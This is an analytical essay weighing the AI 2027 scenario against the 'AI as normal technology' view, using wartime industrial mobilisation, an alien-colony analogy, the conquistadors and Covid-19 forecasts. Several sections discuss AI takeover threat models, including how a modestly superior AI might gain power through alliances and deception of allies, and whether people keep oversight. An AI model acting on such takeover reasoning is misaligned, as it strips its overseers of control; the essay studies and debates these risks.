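AI 2027's figure of a million robots a month is modest by comparison. But weight is a crude measure of how hard something is to make. Readers of the estimate objected that a humanoid robot has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, and that making a billion robots a year might require ten times the world's current lithium production. Kokotajlo replied to another reader that robots and cars share most of their basic components and that software had been the main obstacle. A superintelligence would remove that obstacle almost by definition. The remaining constraints would be factories, materials and the time needed to get a new production line working.

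### SpaceX, Boeing and the factor of five

Kokotajlo bases his argument for the speed-up on the spread of human ability. If the best people at a task are much faster than good professionals, who are much faster than average ones, then human performance is probably not close to any natural limit. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay just above the best person so far. An AI that surpasses the best humans should be able to go faster still.

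He applied this to industry in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He supposed that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, could build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and that a superintelligence could do it at least twice as fast as Musk. Together these make a factor of at least four, and he and his colleagues guessed "maybe like five times faster", though he said they had no actual data on how people differ in this ability. In the June debate, he had put SpaceX's advantage over Boeing at about a factor of five.

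The size of that advantage depends on what is measured. SpaceX launches many times more rockets a year than Boeing's launch joint venture. The gap was smaller the one time NASA gave both companies the same job, which was to build a capsule that could carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA hired them in September 2014. SpaceX first flew astronauts 5.7 years later, in May 2020, and Boeing 9.7 years later, in June 2024, so Boeing took 1.7 times as long. Designing a spacecraft and getting it approved is also closer to the work of AI 2027's first year than launching an existing rocket is.

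Even a reliable factor of five would only compare an excellent company with an ordinary one. The forecast depends instead on the gap between a superintelligence and the people who ran American war production. Ford's managers were among the best in the world at mass production, and they had government support. Kokotajlo's argument makes it plausible that someone could have outperformed them, but it provides no way to estimate by how much.

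Kokotajlo had allowed that in some fields, such as writing, a superintelligence might be only slightly better than the best humans. Narayanan asked how that fitted with an AI at the far extreme of the distribution. Kokotajlo answered that the gap varies by field. He thought the best researchers were orders of magnitude more productive than typical ones, while the best plumber might be only twice as fast as an ordinary one. He preferred to treat transforming a whole economy as one task and to ask how much better some organisations are at it. This position is consistent, but industrial conversion includes a great deal of work like plumbing.

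### Whether the total already includes the bottlenecks

Narayanan's objection about bottlenecks applies directly to this calculation. He illustrated it with the internet, which did not make knowledge work ten times more productive. A brilliant manager can plan a factory in an afternoon, but building it still takes time because the concrete has to set.

When the 80,000 Hours interviewer raised a similar worry about regulation, Kokotajlo asked whether the wartime figure already included that kind of delay. The Americans of the 1940s also had to deal with shortages, untrained workers and machines that didn't work the first time. The three or four years they took include those problems, so a forecaster who adds the same delays again is counting them twice. He would change his mind if someone named a particular bottleneck that superintelligence couldn't get past. People had suggested certain minerals,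 but when he looked into them, none came close to being such a bottleneck.

This is a good answer to anyone who lists ordinary delays as if *AI 2027* had overlooked them. The war also had a shortage of the kind Kokotajlo asked for. By April 1942 Japan had stopped nearly all natural rubber from reaching the United States, which had practically no source of its own. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, a paper for the Business History Conference, concludes that the shortage lowered productivity and harmed the country's military capability. Mobilisation still peaked only a year and a half after April 1942.

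Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent today. In AI 2027, a single Taiwanese company makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, and China considers acting against Taiwan. Replacing that company's factories would be harder than rationing tyres.

The wartime total includes the delays, but dividing it by five assumes that they shrink as well. Suppose one of the four years went on things that no manager could hurry, such as curing concrete, shipping ore and testing planes in the air, and that superintelligence did everything else five times faster:

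1 year + (3 years ÷ 5) = 1.6 years

If two of the four years were fixed and AI made the rest go five times faster, the total would be 2.4 years. The whole conversion could go five times faster only if the fixed part were at most 0.8 years, even if AI did the rest instantly. AI 2027 applies its factor of five to the total, including bottlenecks, so it in effect assumes that at least four fifths of the wartime delay came from human slowness. Nobody has divided the wartime record in this way.

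The aircraft industry also illustrates Kokotajlo's point that people can sometimes find a way around a bottleneck. Before the war, manufacturers built most planes to the buyer's detailed specifications. Constant changes would have ruined mass production, so the military agreed to buy standard models and then altered them at separate centres, according to Ilzetzki. The factories could keep their production lines running while the army and navy still got what they wanted. This arrangement did not require faster workers, and a very capable planner might find many more like it.

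### More planes, lower productivity

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which had risen by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944 and by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. In 1948 it was still about a tenth lower than in 1941. Field therefore disagrees with the long-held view among economists that the war taught American industry to be more efficient. The hours needed to build a particular plane or ship did fall sharply as workers gained experience, and this became a standard example of "learning by doing".

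His main explanation is that factories had to switch suddenly to very different products and then switch back. Shortages also led manufacturers to hoard materials and repeatedly interrupted production. He illustrates the effect of switching with two bombers. A factory gets steadily better at building the B-24, then stops, replaces its specialised machine tools and starts on the B-29, which cost about three times as much. The factory's costs fall again as it learns to build the new plane. Each production run on its own shows rising efficiency, but the factory may be no more efficient at the end than at the beginning.

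Whether the B-29 justified its higher price depends on how many B-24s it was worth. If its longer range, larger load and pressurised cabin made it worth three, it did. Only the government bought bombers, so no market price existed to settle the question. Field therefore relies most on comparing 1941 with 1948, when the economy was on a peacetime footing, and acknowledges that his figures for the war years are less certain. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by his argument.

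Ilzetzki uses monthly reports from aircraft plants on how many hours of labour had gone into the last plane they delivered. His data cover 61 plants and 83 models. The government gave more orders to plants that it expected to do well, so a link between orders and efficiency could mean that orders raised efficiency or that efficiency attracted orders. He therefore uses changes in military strategy to separate the two. If the air force wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, every bomber plant faced higher demand for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency.

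He finds that each extra 1% of demand raised an average plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The effect was larger in plants that were already short of workers or running their machines for long hours, so he calls it "learning by necessity". These plants were more likely to replace nearly handmade production with production lines, subcontract work and keep absenteeism down.

Both findings can be right, because Ilzetzki measures productivity for the same model in the same plant, while Field measures it for all of manufacturing, including the switches from one product to another. Both are also consistent with a fast conversion to war production, because a government that fears defeat will accept a good deal of waste. The United States made 96,000 planes in 1944, even if it made them wastefully.

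Field's result counts more strongly against what AI 2027 expects after the conversion. In that scenario, the robot economy grows because each generation of robots builds better factories for the next, so the product and the machinery keep changing. Wartime manufacturers lost much of their hard-won skill when their products and machinery changed. Field adds that most of what they had learned was specific to particular weapons and had little value once production of those weapons stopped. A superintelligence might lose less, since it could pass everything one factory learned to all the others overnight. But it would still have to replace the machine tools, and constant redesign would slow it down as well as help it.

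### Two percent of GDP

Total government purchases rose from 9% of American GDP at the start of the war to 44% in 1945, according to Ilzetzki. Aircraft alone reached 10% of pre-war GDP. An increase of 35 percentage points would be about $11 trillion a year in the 2026 American economy.

AI investment is large but far smaller than the wartime mobilization. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined total of roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres. That is about 2% of American GDP, and somewhat less without their spending abroad or on things other than AI. The money is private, and very little of it pays for robots or the factories to make them. The government's direct purchases are much smaller. The Defense Department's $800 million in contracts with AI companies in 2025, which Alexander cited in his AI Futures Project reply, came to less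 than 0.003% of GDP. No government has stopped civilian car production so that the factories can make robots.

These figures show that nothing like a war economy exists yet. They are weaker evidence that one will not come, because the United States had also done little by December 1941 compared with what followed. Kokotajlo expects the change of mood only after superintelligence exists. He also thinks investors who have made their money back many times over will be eager to pay for the robots, even without a threat from China.

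People have also compared AI with the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written in about 2019, Martin and Halina objected that the project had a clear goal and that the physics was largely known before it began. Scientists who had left Central Europe in the 1930s had also given the United States an unusual concentration of experts, and fear of a German bomb made their work urgent. Martin and Halina thought the project's cost, about $30 billion in today's money, was far more than any government was spending on a single AI project. Companies have since spent many times that sum. Their other objections have held up better, and the one about known science also applies to comparing AI with bomber production, because the government paid for a huge engineering effort to produce bombers, as it did the bomb, when experts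 already understood how they worked. Martin and Halina thought the electrical grid was a better comparison for AI, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's choice.

### A war that nobody has to declare

Narayanan's first reply to the wartime comparison was political. He agreed that things could go very differently if a country suspended civil liberties and reorganised its whole economy around AI, as if for military production. But he asked why anyone should do so, and the only reason he could see was that each side might assume the other was about to. He regards "AI as normal technology" as partly advice on how to treat AI, and he worried that AI 2027 would encourage the arms race it warns about. He said that a government that had given AI legal authority over factories would already have failed, whether or not a catastrophe followed.

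Kokotajlo took the charge seriously. He said that if he came to regret AI 2027 on his deathbed, this would probably be the reason. But he thought the AI companies were already aiming for something like the scenario and would use the threat from China to ask the government for fewer rules, whatever he wrote. He had gambled that a public warning was more likely to change the outcome than to bring it about. He also stressed that the scenario was a prediction, not a recommendation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said he hoped governments would make a deal to slow down instead of racing.

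Narayanan thought the companies were weaker than this suggests. He said Americans are more apprehensive than excited about AI, and he expected that a public backlash could stop an authoritarian partnership between the companies and the state. Kokotajlo thought fear of losing to China would defeat any such backlash.

The wartime example doesn't show whether a government would mobilise for AI. Americans accepted the end of car production because Japan had attacked them, they were at war with Germany, and the purpose of the bombers was obvious. A lead in AI is harder to see, so a government might not be sure that its rival was ahead until too late, or might wrongly believe that it was. Kokotajlo's one-year figure therefore applies only if at least one government decides to mobilise. Otherwise, companies would have to build robot factories under ordinary laws and with ordinary customers, and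 factory electrification would be a better guide to the pace than Willow Run.

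## The arrival of a more capable species

Kokotajlo's estimate from wartime industry depends on a government that wants to mobilise. His story of slightly superior aliens landing on Earth, from the Bankless debate, depends only on AI arriving and multiplying. People who argue this way often fail to distinguish between three comparisons: the modern humans who replaced the Neanderthals, the small European forces that conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and the imaginary aliens. The two historical cases give some reason to think that a group with a modest advantage can end up in control. They help little in judging how fast AI could do so, because the speed in Kokotajlo's story comes from a number he chose himself.

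### A million arrivals

The million aliens set up a colony, which soon becomes very productive and probably strong militarily. Then people work out what doubling every six months will lead to:

1 million × 2^13 ≈ 8.2 billion

13 × 6 months = 6.5 years

After two years there are 16 million aliens, slightly fewer than the population of the Netherlands. After six and a half years there are about as many aliens as people on Earth. Kokotajlo did not explain why he chose a doubling time of six months, and the result depends heavily on it.

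| Version of the story | Time to pass eight billion |
|---|---|
| A million aliens, doubling every six months | 6.5 years |
| A thousand aliens, doubling every six months | 11.5 years |
| A million aliens, doubling every year | 13 years |
| A million aliens, doubling every 35 years | About 455 years |

The last row uses the human population's highest growth rate ever, about 2% a year in the 1960s. With human birth rates, even brilliant aliens would remain a small minority for centuries.

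The speed comes from copying, and in this respect AI does resemble the aliens. A company can copy a trained model about as easily as any other large file, whereas raising and educating an engineer takes more than twenty years. Running the copies is harder, because each one needs chips and electricity. An AI population can double every six months only if computing power doubles as fast, or if the models come to need less of it.

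A million engineers of average ability who doubled in number every six months would outnumber humanity on the same date as the aliens, so the aliens' superior ability adds little to the calculation.

The aliens are rivals because they are independent. If they took orders from human employers and owned nothing, they would be a vast workforce, and the worry would be the concentration of power among the people giving the orders, which Kokotajlo treats as a separate danger. He regards a superintelligence as independent by definition, since acting on its own in pursuit of its goals is one of the tasks at which it beats the best humans. But the definition covers only what such an AI could do if people let it, and Narayanan disagrees about whether they would.

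### What the Neanderthals lacked

About 70,000 years ago, several kinds of human lived in Eurasia, including Neanderthals and Denisovans. Then a group of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people in the Near East began to expand, and Eurasians today descend mainly from that group. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked Henrich, a Harvard professor of human evolutionary biology, what those people had figured out.

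"We definitely don't know exactly what it was," Henrich answered. A better brain is an unlikely explanation, because Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and geneticists have found no obvious change in the DNA of the expanding group. Henrich suspects that this group had better social organisation, which let it maintain more complex tools, possibly including bows and arrows. DNA evidence also suggests that Neanderthals in Europe lived in very small groups and that the newcomers had a larger population.

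He gave a more recent example from the Arctic. The Inuit spread from northern Alaska to Greenland with dog sleds, boats, bows and customs that kept distant communities in touch. They wiped out the Dorset, who had probably once had better technology. As the Dorset scattered, their languages drifted apart, they lost contact with each other, and they began to lose their tools.

Henrich's best-known evidence is that many lost European explorers starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years, because the explorers didn't know how to find or prepare the local food. The camels of one Australian expedition escaped and did well, since they could find water by instinct. Henrich (2023) concludes that humans have come to rely entirely on large bodies of knowledge learned from others.

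This research supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against comparing AI to a new species. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they argue that nobody can rank species on a single scale of intelligence. They think forecasters should instead consider power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and how technology has increased humanity's power.

Alexander replied for the AI 2027 team with a joke paper that used the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. He wrote that it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and nobody could make good predictions about Mozart or the shrew without knowing that. This is a good answer to the complaint about definitions but a weaker one to the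 point about technology, because Mozart would have written no operas if he had grown up without teachers or instruments.

Henrich's account gives Narayanan and Kapoor less support when it comes to copying. If a group's power depends on how many minds it connects and how well they pass on what they learn, software has enormous advantages. Patel suggested to Henrich that AIs would not need to teach their young, because they could copy everything they knew, and that each one could in effect meet all the others at once. Henrich agreed that this had great potential for expanding what he calls the collective brain, the knowledge that a connected population builds up together.

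He also had doubts, because many innovations began as copying mistakes or chance meetings, and a population of identical AIs might have too few of either. Human societies also learn from wars, epidemics and other shocks. He expected AI to remain a tool at some point in the process, since humans are the ones who care about getting things invented, but he said he had no strong opinions about this.

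The replacement of the Neanderthals is a poor precedent for a slightly cleverer newcomer and a better one for a newcomer that learns and shares knowledge well. It was also extremely slow. The last Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, some 30,000 years after modern humans began their expansion.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

European conquests happened much faster, and Kokotajlo had written about them in 2020, five years before *AI 2027*. His essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, examines how three small expeditions from Spain and Portugal could defeat much larger powers within a few decades of each other. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro attacked the two largest empires in the Americas, and Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

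| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 on landing, 1,000 in the final assault | 168 on arrival | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Rivals of the local rulers |
| Epidemic | Smallpox | Smallpox | None |
| Result | Took the capital in two years, 1519–21 | Full Spanish control after 40 years, 1532–72 | Captured several major ports within a few years |

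Kokotajlo thought that better weapons explained only part of this. Steel armour, horses and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but the Spaniards had few of them, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He guessed that the Europeans also had more experience of this kind of conquest, so they made better plans and knew whom to ally with and when they could get away with breaking a promise.

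He concluded that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over the world. In mildly favourable circumstances, a modest lead in technology and cunning might be enough, even if the AI started with few resources and knew little about the world. He warned that he was not a historian and that a few cases could not prove anything about AI.

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking and was unusually open about how he found his cases. He already had Cortés and Pizarro, wanted a third example, and predicted that something similar had happened elsewhere at about the same time. He then found Afonso, whom he had never heard of before that morning. This is a better test than most writers give their analogies, because he could have found nothing.

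But someone searching for a third success will miss the failures. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, the year Kokotajlo says he completed his plan. Matthew Barnett pointed out a larger omission in a comment on the essay. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas.

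Barnett's explanation was disease. Africans had immunity to the illnesses Europeans carried, but people in the Americas did not. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed their emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war, and Pizarro arrived just after one of them had won. By the estimates Barnett cited, smallpox killed 60 to 90% of the Inca population within a few years.

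Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had won without an epidemic, and that a loss of 90% would not have evened the odds in America. If a small force could normally conquer a region 10,000 times its size, disease might reduce the figure to 1,000, which would still be remarkable. Barnett replied that losing most of its people and leaders weakens a society by more than the number of deaths suggests, and may leave it unable to organise a defence at all. Kokotajlo then pointed out that smallpox had reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and formed his main alliance.

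Kokotajlo first added a caveat to his essay, limiting its conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. After reading three long history books, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he also said that his reading had not changed his overall opinion.

The number of local allies is a bigger problem for the idea that a tiny force conquered a huge one. Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army in the final assault on the Aztec capital, and with their allies they had roughly as many warriors as the defenders. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples with their own political aims.

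Historians have also questioned how strong Europeans were in Asia. In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that military innovation had little to do with European expansion before the Industrial Revolution, and that Europeans succeeded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful Asian and African states. According to a New York Journal of Books review of Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans gained control of the sea largely by default, because the great land empires took little interest in it. Afonso took ports around the edges of these empires but never conquered the empires themselves.

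Kokotajlo's essay takes the allies into account. He wrote that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy, so an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of humans, one of them with AI advisers who end up in charge. The history supports this version of his argument much better than it supports the picture of a few superior newcomers overpowering everyone else.

### Capability and power

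Narayanan said the alien analogy helped him see exactly where he disagreed. He called treating AI as an alien colony "a choice that we will not make", then immediately softened this to a choice that people don't have to make. He and Kapoor separate an AI's capability, or what it can do, from its power, which depends on what people permit it to do. People could build a very capable AI and still refuse to let it own property, lobby governments or have legal status. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes AI as a tool that humans can and should keep under control. Narayanan also thinks it is a mistake to compare AI with a person who has no technology, because better AI makes its human users more capable too.

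Kokotajlo accepted that capability and power are separate in principle, but he expected capability to lead to power in practice. A company with a superintelligence would have something extremely valuable, and he expected the government to let the company use it freely for fear of losing to China.

The conquest of Mexico illustrates his point. The people of Mexico never decided together whether to let the Spaniards in. The Tlaxcalans, who had long resented the Aztecs, had good reasons to join Cortés, and the Spaniards later broke the treaties with their allies. Narayanan is right that handing power to AI is a choice, but "we" may never get to make that choice together. A single government or company could make it for everyone else if it expects to gain from letting its AI act freely.

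When telling the alien story, Kokotajlo first said that humans would naturally unite against aliens and hesitate to put them in charge of an army. Then he remembered that people had often given outsiders much the same kind of power under colonialism. He expected even less resistance to AI, because the companies would assure everyone, themselves included, that their AIs were only following instructions.

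Narayanan pays less attention to the AI companies. He thinks the important decisions belong to the hospitals, banks, schools and law firms that use AI. He expects them to insist on oversight, since in most fields an unsupervised AI would be only slightly more efficient and much riskier. Kokotajlo thinks the efficiency gain would be massive in many fields. An AI's superiority hardly affects the alien arithmetic, but it matters a good deal here because the better an AI performs without supervision, the more an organisation gives up by supervising it.

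Narayanan's strongest objection to the alien story is that it puts all humans on one side and all AIs on the other, which assumes the AIs share a goal and work together. He wants developers to build AI systems that guard against each other, so that the best defence against a malfunctioning AI is another AI. Kokotajlo called this kind of research great but predicted that the companies would not invest enough in it.

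The conquistadors in Kokotajlo's analogy were also badly divided. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fought a civil war during its conquest. Kokotajlo inferred that competing AIs could also take over the world. The parallel is not very close, because Cortés's Spanish rivals wanted his prize for themselves and did not intend to protect the Aztecs, whereas Narayanan's guard systems would exist to protect people. Whether they would do so reliably is an engineering question that can't be settled by studying the conquest of Mexico.

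Another important difference is that AI companies train their models and run them on machines that the companies can switch off, whereas the Aztecs had no part in creating the Spaniards and did not own their ships. Control over AI gives people a strong initial advantage, which they keep for as long as they are willing to use it.

Kokotajlo and Narayanan both care how much time there is to prepare. Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic if superintelligence were another fifteen years away, because research on controlling AI would have time to mature. Narayanan admitted that if capabilities accelerated massively and control research did not, "we're in a bad place".

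### Two million years of growth

The historical cases cannot establish how much time there is. Modern humans took about 30,000 years to replace the Neanderthals, while Cortés captured the Aztec capital in two years. Europeans traded along the African coast for about four centuries before they conquered most of the interior. Kokotajlo's six months has no precedent in these cases, because no earlier newcomers could copy themselves.

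The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, tried to find a pattern in the growth of the whole human economy. He put together estimates of world output from two million BC to the present and modelled them as a series of "modes". Within each mode, output doubles at a steady rate, and each new mode is far faster than the one before. These are the results of the model he preferred:

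| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times as fast |

The date for industry looks odd because the model treats the Industrial Revolution as a long transition that was still under way in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years. Hanson combined an old mode, with output x, and a new one, with output y, in this formula:

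total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number *a* determines how abruptly the new mode takes over. If *a* is 1, the outputs of the two modes add up. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* close to 0 makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which also helped farmers produce more. The two camps in the AI debate could express part of their disagreement as a difference over the value of *a*. AI that replaces workers should bring a sharp transition, as farming did, while AI that helps them should bring a gradual one.

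To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones:

6.3 years ÷ 246 ≈ 1.3 weeks

6.3 years ÷ 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks

An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow by a larger factor within six years of the first noticeable change than it had in the previous two million years. Hanson called the prediction fantastic, but added that similar predictions made before farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic.

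The two results agree closely, but two transitions are little evidence for a pattern. Hanson got a third figure, 2.1 weeks, by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode, though he acknowledged that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output. The early data are also thin, since only two of the 54 points in his series are older than 10,000 BC and both come from rough population estimates.

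Hanson's alternative model fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It splits the industrial era into two modes, which makes the recent speed-ups much smaller. The next doubling time could then be anything from under three weeks to four years. Kokotajlo's six months falls within this range, but so might almost any estimate from someone impressed by AI.

In the preferred model, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year, halfway between their two rates. The world economy actually grew by 3 to 4% a year in the 2010s. This is evidence against the model, but not against the possibility of a new mode. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has studied long-run growth, notes that each earlier slowdown ended in a burst of innovation.

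Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the much faster growth of the last two centuries could reflect either a new growth mode or continuous acceleration. The "ignorance perspective" in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* is a more modest argument that needs neither model. It gives some probability to growth speeding up again, because growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons that economists do not fully understand. The abstract of another version of Hanson's paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode within the next century.

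Hanson also tested his method using only data up to 1900. His preferred model gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method was less reliable for dates than for growth rates. Its dates for the next transition ranged from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120.

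## Forecasts of Covid-19 in early 2020

Hanson's forecast of the next growth mode will take decades to check, but similar forecasts about Covid-19 could be checked within weeks. People had to decide whether to trust a steep growth curve or how earlier outbreaks had usually ended. In his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander uses the pandemic as an example of base rates misleading people when something is growing exponentially. The case counts from those weeks support him on how large the pandemic became. But forecasts that simply extended the curve were also badly wrong, and experts who understood exponential growth still guessed too low.

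### Growthers and base-raters

The economist Tyler Cowen described the two ways of thinking in *How Fast Will The New Coronavirus Spread* (Bloomberg Opinion, March 3, 2020). "Growthers" extrapolated from the growth in cases. Some scientists thought that cases were doubling about every seven days, and at that rate a small outbreak can overwhelm hospitals within a few months. Cowen thought this view was most common among people in mathematics, finance and technology, who are used to compound returns and to the exponential growth of computing power.

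"Base-raters" began by asking how often such a disaster had happened before. Major pandemics had been rare in recent decades, and the SARS and Ebola outbreaks had largely petered out. Base-raters accepted that cases were growing exponentially but doubted that the growth rate would stay the same for long, even if they couldn't say what would change it. Cowen cited the political scientist Philip Tetlock's finding that base rates often predict better than experts do, but he counted the 2008 financial crisis and the election of Donald Trump against the base-raters. He ended the column undecided but increasingly worried.

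Alexander's summary makes the base-raters' argument look weaker than Cowen's account did. In the AI Futures Project version, they say the risk is too speculative to worry about because nobody has yet proved that the virus can leave China and spread equally well elsewhere. Cowen attributed neither claim to them, and by the day he wrote, the virus had reached 72 countries outside China.

Alexander was criticising how Narayanan and Kapoor treat "speculative" risks, meaning risks that further research might show to be zero. The label of base-rater fits them poorly on this subject, because they argue that an AI catastrophe has no useful reference class. It better suits their forecast of slow diffusion, which they base on how long earlier technologies took to spread.

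### What each method predicted

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a count of confirmed cases every day. On March 3, WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) gave 10,565 cases outside China. Six days earlier WHO had counted 2,918. Cases had therefore grown 3.6-fold in six days, which means they were doubling every 3.23 days, more than twice as fast as in Cowen's column. A growther could have used either rate to forecast the total for April 3, which was 31 days away:

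10,565 × 2^(31 ÷ 7) ≈ 228,000

10,565 × 2^(31 ÷ 3.23) ≈ 8 million

A base rate gives the probability of a pandemic, not a number of cases, so comparing it with these forecasts takes some interpretation. One reading is that the outbreak outside China would end up about as large as the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which had roughly 30,000 cases. A less optimistic forecaster might have assumed that every day would bring 1,792 new cases, as March 3 had. The table compares these four forecasts with the number of cases outside China.

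| Forecast made on March 3 | April 3 | May 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The outbreak ends at the size of Ebola in 2014 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,792 new cases every day | 66,000 | 118,000 |
| Cases double every 7 days | 228,000 | 4 million |
| Cases double every 3.23 days | 8 million | 4 billion |
| Confirmed cases | 890,000 | About 3.2 million |

On April 3 the actual number was 30 times the Ebola forecast, four times the seven-day forecast and about a ninth of the fastest forecast. The growthers' two forecasts were closer than the Ebola forecast, but they differed from each other by a factor of about 36. By May 2 the faster rate would have meant that more than half of humanity had caught the virus. The seven-day forecast was only about a quarter too high by then, but this was luck, because cases had grown much faster than the forecast rate in March and much more slowly in April.

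Growth rates also differed widely between countries. According to WHO, South Korea had 10,062 cases on April 3, about twice as many as a month before. Over the same month, the American total rose from 64 to 213,600, doubling every two to three days, though some of that increase came from wider testing. China's total rose by 3%. Even a forecaster who understood the virus perfectly would have needed to predict how each country would respond to it.

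### How the curve bent

The slowdown in April was dramatic. The worldwide total doubled in about 13 days in the first half of the month, but by the second half it was on course to take more than 23 days. The number of new cases per day barely grew, from 75,828 on April 3 to 85,678 on April 18 (WHO) and 91,977 on May 2 (WHO). Someone who assumed on April 3 that the daily number would stay constant would have predicted this total for May 2:

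972,303 + 29 × 75,828 ≈ 3.17 million

The actual figure was 3.27 million, so this forecast was 3% too low. A forecast made with the same method a month earlier, for cases outside China, was too low by a factor of 13.

Cowen had written that the doubling would not go on forever, because people would become immune and hold fewer large gatherings. Immunity can't have contributed much by May, when confirmed cases amounted to about 0.04% of the world's population, even if the true number of infections was many times higher. Lockdowns and other changes in behaviour are a much better explanation for the slowdown, and limited testing may also have reduced the counts.

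The base-raters were therefore right that the growth rate would not last, but it fell too late for their forecast to be correct. Covid-19 had passed SARS's toll of 774 deaths by February 9, according to Good Judgment Open (2020), a forecasting website. By May 2 it had killed about 230,000 people, roughly 300 times as many as SARS.

### Halley's Comet and Ebola

Alexander asked whether it was unfair to highlight Covid-19 instead of the many alarms that came to nothing, such as the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, when some people feared poisonous gas from the comet's tail. He thought it was fair, saying he was only asking people to use the best tools they have for decisions under uncertainty, probably some mixture of expert judgement, weighing risks against benefits, and common sense. He objected to people who are very unsure whether something is dangerous but act as if they were certain it is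 safe.

This is a reasonable defence of his advice on decisions, since a single example is enough to show that an unproven danger can turn out to be real. But to estimate how often a steep curve keeps rising, a forecaster needs to look at the false alarms as well as the warnings that came true.

Ebola is a better test than the comet, because nothing about the comet was growing. Alexander discussed Ebola in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). In 2014 the CDC, the American public health agency, warned that there could be a million Ebola cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000, nearly all of them in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. The warning was too high by a factor of about 33, almost exactly as far off as the forecast that Covid-19 would stay the size of Ebola, but in the opposite direction.

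Other Ebola forecasts were also poor. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites a review in which only 37% of published predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of seven "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred.

Alexander pointed out that warnings about Ebola may have helped to contain it. If so, the people who gave the warnings deserve credit, but a forecast of case numbers has to account for the response to them.

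The base rate was also uncertain. Besides SARS and Ebola, Cowen's column mentioned HIV and the flu epidemics of 1957 and 1968, all three of which spread around the world. The share of earlier outbreaks that became pandemics was zero of two if only SARS and Ebola were counted, but three of five if all were included.

### The best available judgement

Tetlock's "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, provided some of the best judgement available in early 2020. On February 20 they gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later. According to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), in early March they were up to 96% confident that the total on March 20 would be between 100,000 and 200,000. A week before that date, they still gave a 13% chance of more than 200,000. The total reported by WHO (2020) was 234,073 cases.

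The superforecasters' expectations were consistent with exponential growth. If cases outside China had doubled every seven days after March 3, the world total on March 20 would have been only about 137,000, well inside the range they expected. A growther who trusted the rate in Cowen's column would also have forecast too few cases. A single surprise is also weak evidence against a forecaster, since events with a 3% probability sometimes happen.

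Alexander took a similar view in April 2020, when he wrote that predicting the scale of the pandemic in mid-February had been really hard and noted that the stock market had reached a record high on February 12. He thought the people who prepared early had reacted more sensibly than the experts to the same odds, and had not necessarily given a pandemic a higher probability. If he was right, their success is little evidence that growthers make better forecasts than base-raters.

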